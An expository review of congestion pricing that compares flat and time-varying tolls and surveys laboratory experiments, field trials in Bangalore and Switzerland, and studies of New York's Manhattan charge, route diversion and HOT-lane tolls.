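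They compare the flat toll that raises the most revenue with tolls that vary continuously over the morning peak. The result depends on how much commuters dislike time on the subway. If a minute of subway travel is as unpleasant as 1.5 to 5 minutes of driving, a range they base on earlier estimates, the flat toll raises at most 20% less revenue than the varying tolls. It increases the total cost of commuting, which includes delays and arriving early or late, by at most 8% over the minimum.

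A flat toll can do so well because the subway limits how bad congestion can get. Without a toll, delays grow until driving is no better than taking the subway. A toll equal to the advantage of driving on uncongested streets over taking the subway has the same effect on commuters' choices, but drivers spend money instead of time, and traffic keeps moving. If the subway is much less attractive than estimated, the flat toll can raise less than half of the possible revenue.

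The same comparison for the bridge between San Francisco and Oakland gives a smaller loss of revenue, at most 10%, but an increase in total cost of up to 25%. In the morning peak, the bridge can carry about 70% of the people who want to cross at their preferred time, while the streets in the New York zone can carry only about 20%. More commuters therefore drive across the bridge, and a toll that varies over time can do more to spread them out.

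In the New York model, $9 is the best flat toll if a minute on the subway is as unpleasant as 1.83 minutes of driving. At that ratio, the toll raises about 97% of the highest possible revenue and keeps total cost within 1% of its minimum. The 1.83 is the value at which the model's best toll matches the actual one, not a result from a survey of commuters, so the 97% measures how well the toll works if New York has already set it correctly.

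## How people change routes when roads are priced

Drivers in a simulation know every charge and change route to save a few seconds. Researchers have used three settings to test how closely real people match this behaviour. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets every travel time and toll, so researchers can use the theory to make an exact prediction. In a randomised field trial, commuters pay charges on their own daily trips, but there are too few of them to change the traffic. When a city charges everyone, the traffic does change, but nobody can observe the same city on the same days without the charge.

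### A bridge, a highway and eighteen people

In *A Route Choice Experiment with an Efficient Toll*, Hartman (2009) had people play a version of Pigou's two-road example for money. In each round, 18 participants chose between a highway that always took 20 minutes and a bridge that took 9 minutes plus one minute for each person on it. Each imaginary minute cost a participant 10 points, worth 20 cents. After every round, participants learned how many people had used the bridge. The first 20 rounds had no toll. In the next 20, the bridge had a toll of 60 points, equivalent to six minutes. Hartman ran ten sessions, one of them with only 17 people.

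With Q people on the bridge and no toll, the routes take the same time when 9 + Q = 20, so in theory 11 people use the bridge. The toll changes the condition to 15 + Q = 20, which lowers the predicted number to 5. Total travel time is lowest with 5 or 6 people on the bridge, so the toll was close to ideal.

On average, 10.88 people used the bridge without the toll and 5.65 with it. Without the toll, every session's average was within 1.1 of 11. Hartman attributes the slightly high average with the toll to people getting used to the new rules. In one session, 13 people took the bridge in the first round with the toll, then 8, 7 and 7 in the next three.

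Individual rounds were far less regular. One group had exactly 11 people on the bridge in the third round. In the next round, two of them left and six others joined, so 15 people had a trip of 24 minutes. Participants switched routes about a third of the time without the toll and about a quarter of the time with it. If everyone had settled on a route, nobody would have switched. If everyone had chosen at random each round, with the probabilities that make both routes equally good, they would have switched 48% of the time without the toll and 36% with it.

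This movement adds travel time even if the average load is right. Total travel time in the game is Q² − 11Q + 360 minutes, a curve that bends upward, so a round with above-average load adds more time than a round equally far below average saves. Without the toll, the average trip took 20.20 minutes, slightly longer than if everyone had always taken the highway. With the toll, it took 18.51 minutes, 1% above the minimum, and nearly all of that excess came from fluctuation around the average load.

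Hartman also describes an experiment by Selten and colleagues (2007), in which 18 people chose between two congestible roads for 200 rounds without a toll. The load on each road again averaged close to the prediction but kept fluctuating. Participants tended to switch roads after a bad round, and those who switched most often earned less. Participants switched less when they also learned the travel time on the other road.

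In a city, such fluctuations could be much smaller as a share of traffic. If 18 people choose at random with the probabilities for the untolled bridge, the number of bridge users has a standard deviation of about 2, or 12% of the total. For 18,000 people choosing independently, it is about 66, or 0.4%. But drivers who all hear the same traffic report don't choose independently.

### Who ends up on the tolled road

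Hartman gave every participant the same value of time. *Learning to accept welfare-enhancing policies* (Janusch, Kroll and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment that varied it among 192 students in groups of six. Route A took 4 minutes plus one minute per user, and route B always took 12 minutes. The experimenters assigned the six members of each group values of 12, 11, 10, 4, 3 and 2 tokens per minute.

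Route A takes only 10 minutes even with all six people on it, so everyone should use it if it is free. With a toll of 21 tokens, only the three people who value their time most should still use it. They each save 5 minutes, which is worth at least 50 tokens to them. A fourth user would come from the low-value half of the group and save 4 minutes, worth at most 16 tokens, which is less than the toll.

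| Experiment | Toll | Predicted users of the congestible route | Average users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hartman | none | 11 of 18 | 10.88 |
| Hartman | 60 points | 5 of 18 | 5.65 |
| Janusch and colleagues | none | 6 of 6 | 5.6 |
| Janusch and colleagues | 21 tokens | 3 of 6 | 3.6 |

The toll also has to get the right people onto route A. When the three people with a high value of time take it, the group's travel time costs 339 tokens per round. When the three with a low value of time take it instead, each route carries the same number of people, but the cost is 459 tokens, more than the 420 tokens when everyone uses route A. In the tolled rounds, 85–95% of high-value participants took route A, depending on their exact value of time and the refund rule, compared with 16–46% of low-value participants.

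Sorting improved with practice. In groups that got all the toll revenue back, the toll achieved 53% of the possible saving in its first five rounds and 74% in the next five. Some low-value participants needed time to learn that the faster route was not worth the toll to them.

The refund may have weakened the toll. Some groups got back all the revenue in equal shares, while others got back only 40% of it. Low-value participants used route A more often in the groups with the full refund. With a full refund in a group of six, someone who pays 21 tokens gets a sixth of their own payment back, so the toll costs them 17.5 tokens, only 1.5 more than the 16 tokens a fourth user could save. In a city, a driver would get back a negligible share of their own toll.

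In a review of travel experiments, Dixit, Ortmann and colleagues (2017) explain that the experiments rely on rewards large enough to be the participants' main motive. The experimenter can then set the value of a minute. The experiments can therefore show whether people find an equilibrium when the costs are known, but not how much a commuter would pay to avoid a real detour.

### A charged area on the way to work

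In Bangalore, drivers paid for crossing an area on their usual route and could avoid the charge by driving around it. Kreindler (2024), in *Peak-Hour Road Congestion Pricing*, recruited 497 commuters at petrol stations and recorded their trips with a phone app. Of these, 254 had a usual route where a circular charged area, with a radius of 250 to 1,000 metres, would leave a reasonable detour. According to Google Maps, the detours took 3 to 14 minutes longer than the usual route, and 6.5 minutes longer on average.

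Each driver faced this charge for one week, either the first or the last of the experiment. It was 80 rupees for some drivers and 160 for others, and they paid it at most once in the morning and once in the evening. The app deducted the money from a prepaid account, and drivers kept the remaining balance.

Before the experiment, drivers took a detour on 8–12% of their trips from home to work. In the first week, the share was 40% among drivers who faced the charge and 12% among those who would face it later. Drivers were randomly assigned to the two groups, so a change in Bangalore's traffic cannot explain the difference. When the later group faced the charge, its share rose to about 35%.

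This is a large response, but a standard model predicts a larger one. The average wage in the sample was 165 rupees an hour. At that wage, 6.5 minutes are worth about 18 rupees, and the 14 minutes added by the longest detours are worth less than 40. Drivers who valued their time at this wage and knew the charge would all have taken the detour, yet most trips still went through the charged area.

Kreindler's preferred explanation is that drivers place a high value on their time, estimated at 595 rupees an hour (more than three times the average wage), and face a cost of changing habits, estimated at 82 rupees for each switch of route. However, about half the treated drivers in a phone survey could not remember features of their charge. If half the participants ignored the charge, the estimated value of time falls to 29 rupees an hour. Drivers also overestimated the detours, which they thought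 took 13.6 minutes longer on average. The share of drivers who switch is therefore much better established than why the others do not.

Drivers who had paid the charge in the first week still took a detour on about 20% of trips in the three weeks after it ended. Some may have kept taking it because they had discovered a good route. But the effect also lasted among drivers who had used a detour before the experiment, which is why Kreindler includes a switching cost in the model. In Wardrop's model, only current costs matter, so drivers should return to their old routes once the charge is gone.

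Kreindler tested departure times separately, in weeks without the area charge. Drivers paid a rate per kilometre that rose towards the peak and fell after it, with a maximum of 12 or 24 rupees. Before the morning peak, they left about 3 to 4 minutes earlier on average. The number of morning trips did not fall, but this is weak evidence about whether a charge makes people give up driving, because participants also paid a fee on weekdays when they made no trips.

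The experiment had too few participants to change the city's congestion, so it measures how individuals respond while everyone else's behaviour stays the same. If all of Bangalore's drivers faced a charge on one road, the detours would fill up and the charged road would become faster, so fewer people would want to switch.

### When drivers can also leave the car at home

In *Pigovian Transport Pricing in Practice*, Hintermann, Schoeman and colleagues (2026) describe a Swiss trial in which participants could respond to a charge however they liked. For eight weeks, the researchers tracked the trips of about 3,600 urban residents who drove at least twice a week. After four weeks, a random third received a budget, 144 francs on average, and kept whatever remained after the researchers deducted the external costs of their trips. Another third received only information about these costs, and the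 rest served as a control group.

The price covered climate damage, air pollution, noise, accidents and congestion, and applied to every means of transport. For driving, it averaged 12 cents per kilometre, including 2.4 cents for congestion. Participants estimated that driving already cost them about 59 cents per kilometre.

The charge reduced external costs by 4.6%. Participants travelled about as far as before, but they drove less and walked, cycled and used public transport more. Driving fewer kilometres accounted for 78% of the reduction. Information alone had no statistically significant effect on the sample as a whole.

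The remaining 22% covers everything else, including changes of route and departure time. But driving fewer kilometres explains only 30% of the fall in congestion costs, and the other 70% comes from changes such as avoiding busy roads or hours. The average morning car trip started earlier, which could mean that people left earlier or that they stopped driving on trips they used to make later.

A 2021 press release on the trial, distributed by the German science news service idw, listed switching routes among the ways participants reduced costs. But the paper does not measure route changes separately, so it can't show how much they contributed.

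The trial was also not a strong test of route choice. The model assumes that drivers have full information, but the trial's design did not let participants look up the price of a trip in advance. They saw average costs per kilometre for each means of transport and a weekly summary of what their own trips had cost. A driver choosing between two roads knew that driving was expensive but not which road was cheaper.

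Hintermann and colleagues estimate that a simple carbon tax would achieve 35% of the benefits of the full charge, and that adding a per-kilometre charge for harm to health would raise this to 86%. Both charges resemble the constant externality factors in the theory. But the model behind these estimates holds routes and departure times fixed, so it leaves out two of the main ways drivers could respond to a congestion price and may understate the value of letting the charge vary with traffic.

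*Transport Pricing to Promote E-biking and Reduce Externalities* (Roth, Schwab and colleagues, 2025) reports a second trial, which applied a similar charge to 1,085 people who had access to an e-bike, a car and public transport. External costs fell by 6.9%. One possible reason for the larger effect is that a good alternative makes it easier to give up the car, but the two samples may also differ in other ways.

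The first Swiss trial shows why a control group matters as well. When Hintermann and colleagues compared participants before and after the charge began, without a control group, they overestimated its effect because travel also changed with the seasons. Studies of real city charges have to separate the charge's effect from such changes without random assignment.

### Faster streets inside and outside New York's zone

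New York began charging vehicles that enter Manhattan south of 60th Street in January 2025. According to NBER's *Impact of New York City's Congestion Pricing Program*, the peak charge applies from 5 am to 9 pm on weekdays and 9 am to 9 pm on weekends. Cars pay $9 a day, and trucks and buses pay $14.40 to $21.60. *Human mobility shapes how urban policy effects spread across cities* (2026) reports that 27 million fewer vehicles entered the zone in the first year, which reduced traffic by 11%.

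Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* that New York's congestion charge raised speeds in the zone by 11%. The first version of their paper, *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*, estimated 15%. That version used Google Maps data and compared New York with other cities to avoid attributing changes common to all of them to the charge.

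Cook and colleagues attribute the large gains in speed to steep congestion functions, meaning that a small reduction in traffic on a crowded road saves a lot of time. The formula planners use most can produce changes of this size. If the load on a road is about 1.25 times its capacity, cutting the load by 11% raises the speed by 11%. The comparison is rough because the number of vehicles entering the zone is not the load on any particular street.

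Other cities may gain less. Kreindler found that in Bangalore, travel time per kilometre rises linearly with the number of vehicles on the roads, even in heavy traffic. In a simulation based on this relationship, the best charges for different departure times shorten the average trip by only 2.5 minutes, from 37.5 to 35.

Speeds in New York also rose outside the zone, especially on roads that many drivers use to reach it. A driver who takes the subway instead of driving into Manhattan frees space along the whole of the old route, most of which may be outside the zone. Each trip outside the zone gained little, but such trips are so numerous that they account for most of the total benefit to drivers. In the first version of the paper, Cook and colleagues estimated that benefit at $14.3 million a week or more, not counting any use of the revenue.

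This would be hard to explain if demand were fixed, because the traffic that left the zone would have to go somewhere else. In a simulation of an entry charge for central Berlin, where drivers could only change their routes, the charge removed at most 2.4% of the drivers from the zone. New York differs from Berlin in many ways, but the size of the drop and the higher speeds outside the zone both suggest that many people stopped driving there. *Public transit gains and spatially uneven travel demand changes after NYC congestion* (2026) finds that use of public transport increased, which is consistent with this.

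Some drivers may have changed when they travel. Pandit (2025), in *Behavioral Responses to Time-Varying Congestion Pricing*, looked for people who shifted their trips to just outside the charged hours, and found a shift of 5.75% around 5 am on weekdays, when the peak charge begins, and none at the other times when the charge changes. Changes in departure time can therefore explain only a small part of the fall in traffic, unless people moved their trips by several hours.

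The charge also depends on the type of vehicle. Taxi passengers pay 75 cents per trip, so it takes 12 taxi trips in the zone to match what one private car pays for the day. Ostrovsky and Yang (2025) argue that this makes the scheme less effective, because private cars are a minority of the traffic there. In the model's terms, the charge gives taxis a much lower externality factor than private cars, although a taxi delays others about as much on any given street.

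### Diversion to unpriced roads

Drivers who still want to cross the city can go around the charged zone. *Cordon Tolls and Urban Traffic Volumes* (2026) compares official toll data from New York with counts from traffic recorders and reports that traffic spilled over onto the East River bridges and Manhattan streets north of the zone. This does not necessarily contradict the higher speeds that Cook and colleagues found outside the zone.

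Suppose 100 drivers used to take an approach road and then cross the zone. After the charge begins, 70 take the train and 30 use the same approach road but then drive around the zone. The zone loses 100 cars and the approach road loses 70, while the streets around the zone gain 30. So traffic outside the zone falls on some roads and rises on others, and the average change depends on which roads a study includes.

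Diversion also makes it harder to measure the charge's effect inside the zone. If traffic there falls by 10% and drivers who avoid the charge raise traffic on nearby streets by 5%, a comparison with those streets gives a difference of 15 percentage points. A third of that difference is extra traffic on the streets used as the baseline. Distant streets or other cities avoid this problem, but they may differ from Manhattan in ways unrelated to the charge.

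Whether a study finds an effect can even depend on how it compares places. *Human mobility shapes how urban policy effects spread across cities* looks at visits to Manhattan, not at traffic. The charge appears to have reduced visits by 6.5% when the paper compares places within New York by geography, but the paper finds no significant change when it groups places by how people move between them.

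Ambulance response times suggest that diversion was limited. Chikish, Colman and colleagues (2026) find in *Congestion Pricing and EMS Response Time* that emergency response times improved after the charge began, with little sign that it had moved delays to adjacent areas. Response times depend on more than traffic, but a large increase in congestion just outside the zone would probably have slowed ambulances there.

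In 2012, a court unexpectedly suspended Milan's road charge, which allowed a comparison of conditions with and without it over a short period. *The Effects of Road Pricing on Driver Behavior and Air Pollution* (Gibson and Carnovale, 2015) found that the charge had moved some drivers to unpriced roads and unpriced hours but had still reduced air pollution. Both findings are compatible with the theory, in which a charge limits only the quantity it prices.

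### When a higher price attracts drivers

On some motorways in Minnesota, solo drivers can pay to use a less congested lane, and the toll rises as that lane fills up. Janson and Levinson (2014), in *HOT or Not*, found that more drivers chose to pay when the toll was higher, apparently the opposite of what the theory predicts. They attribute this to drivers taking a high toll as a sign of heavy traffic ahead.

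For example, suppose the toll lane saves 2 minutes on a quiet day, when the toll is $1, and 12 minutes on a busy day, when the toll is $4. Drivers can't see the traffic ahead, but they know this pattern from experience. For someone who values time at 40 cents a minute, the lane is worth 80 cents when the sign shows $1 and $4.80 when it shows $4, so this driver pays only the higher toll.

The proof that a higher price cannot increase the priced quantity assumes that demand and the travel-time functions stay the same when the price changes. In ordinary toll records, the price is high because traffic is heavy, so comparing high and low prices also means comparing different traffic conditions. To isolate the effect of the price, an authority would have to change it independently of the traffic.

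Even that may not be enough if drivers lack full information. Suppose the operator in the example shows $4 on a quiet day as an experiment. Drivers who don't know about the experiment still expect to save 12 minutes, so many pay, although they save only 2. If a second sign showed the actual travel times, drivers would learn nothing new about the traffic from the price, and raising it would only make the lane less attractive. Over time, drivers would also notice if the toll were no longer related to congestion.

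Drivers can infer how busy a road is that day from a marginal-cost toll that varies with traffic, but not from a fixed charge like New York's, which is the same on busy and quiet days. An authority that introduces a varying toll should therefore expect drivers to respond both to the price and to what it implies about traffic, at least until they have a better source of information.

### Why field studies do not observe a Wardrop equilibrium directly

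To check Wardrop's condition, a researcher would need to know the cost, as travellers perceive it, of every route between two places, including routes that nobody uses. Traffic counters record loads and phones record speeds, but neither measures how much a driver values a minute or how long the driver thinks the other route would take.

In the Bangalore data, some drivers took a detour before any charge, although it was slower according to Google Maps. The traffic may not have been in equilibrium, or these drivers may have had a reason for the detour, such as a stop on the way. Kreindler's model represents such reasons as random changes in how attractive each route is. But if a researcher can add unobserved costs to any route, almost every pattern of traffic is an equilibrium for *some* set of costs. Laboratory experiments largely avoid this problem because the experimenter assigns the costs.

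Assuming a single value of time makes the problem worse. Hintermann and colleagues estimate that people would pay 10 francs to save an hour of driving, but 37 francs to save an hour on public transport. These are averages, and individual values vary. If one driver takes a slow free road and another takes a fast tolled one, we can't tell from their travel times alone whether both chose the best route given their value of time or one of them made a mistake.

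Real traffic also has no steady state. In Bangalore, a trip that takes 40 minutes at 7 am takes over an hour at 9 am. Even if two routes take equally long at every departure time, their average times over the morning can differ if more people use one of them at the peak. A researcher who only has the averages would wrongly conclude that drivers could save time by switching routes.

Drivers may also still be learning. Hartman's participants had only two roads and saw the result of each round immediately, yet some groups needed several rounds to adjust to the toll. City commuters face hundreds of routes, and the weather, roadworks and other people's plans change daily.

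Field studies can more easily test predictions about *changes*. Under the theory, charging for a single road or zone cannot increase traffic there, even if people can stop driving. Traffic fell in all three cases, measured by the share of trips through the charged areas in Bangalore, the number of vehicles entering Manhattan, and the number of bridge users in Hartman's laboratory.

Each of these results compares a charge with no charge. The theory also predicts how traffic responds as a price rises, including the prices at which new routes come into use and the price above which further increases have no effect. Testing this requires several prices on the same network. Kreindler used two charges for the area, 80 and 160 rupees, and drivers seemed to avoid the higher one more often, but the estimated difference was too imprecise to be sure. The Minnesota lanes have many more prices, but those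 prices vary mostly because the traffic changes.
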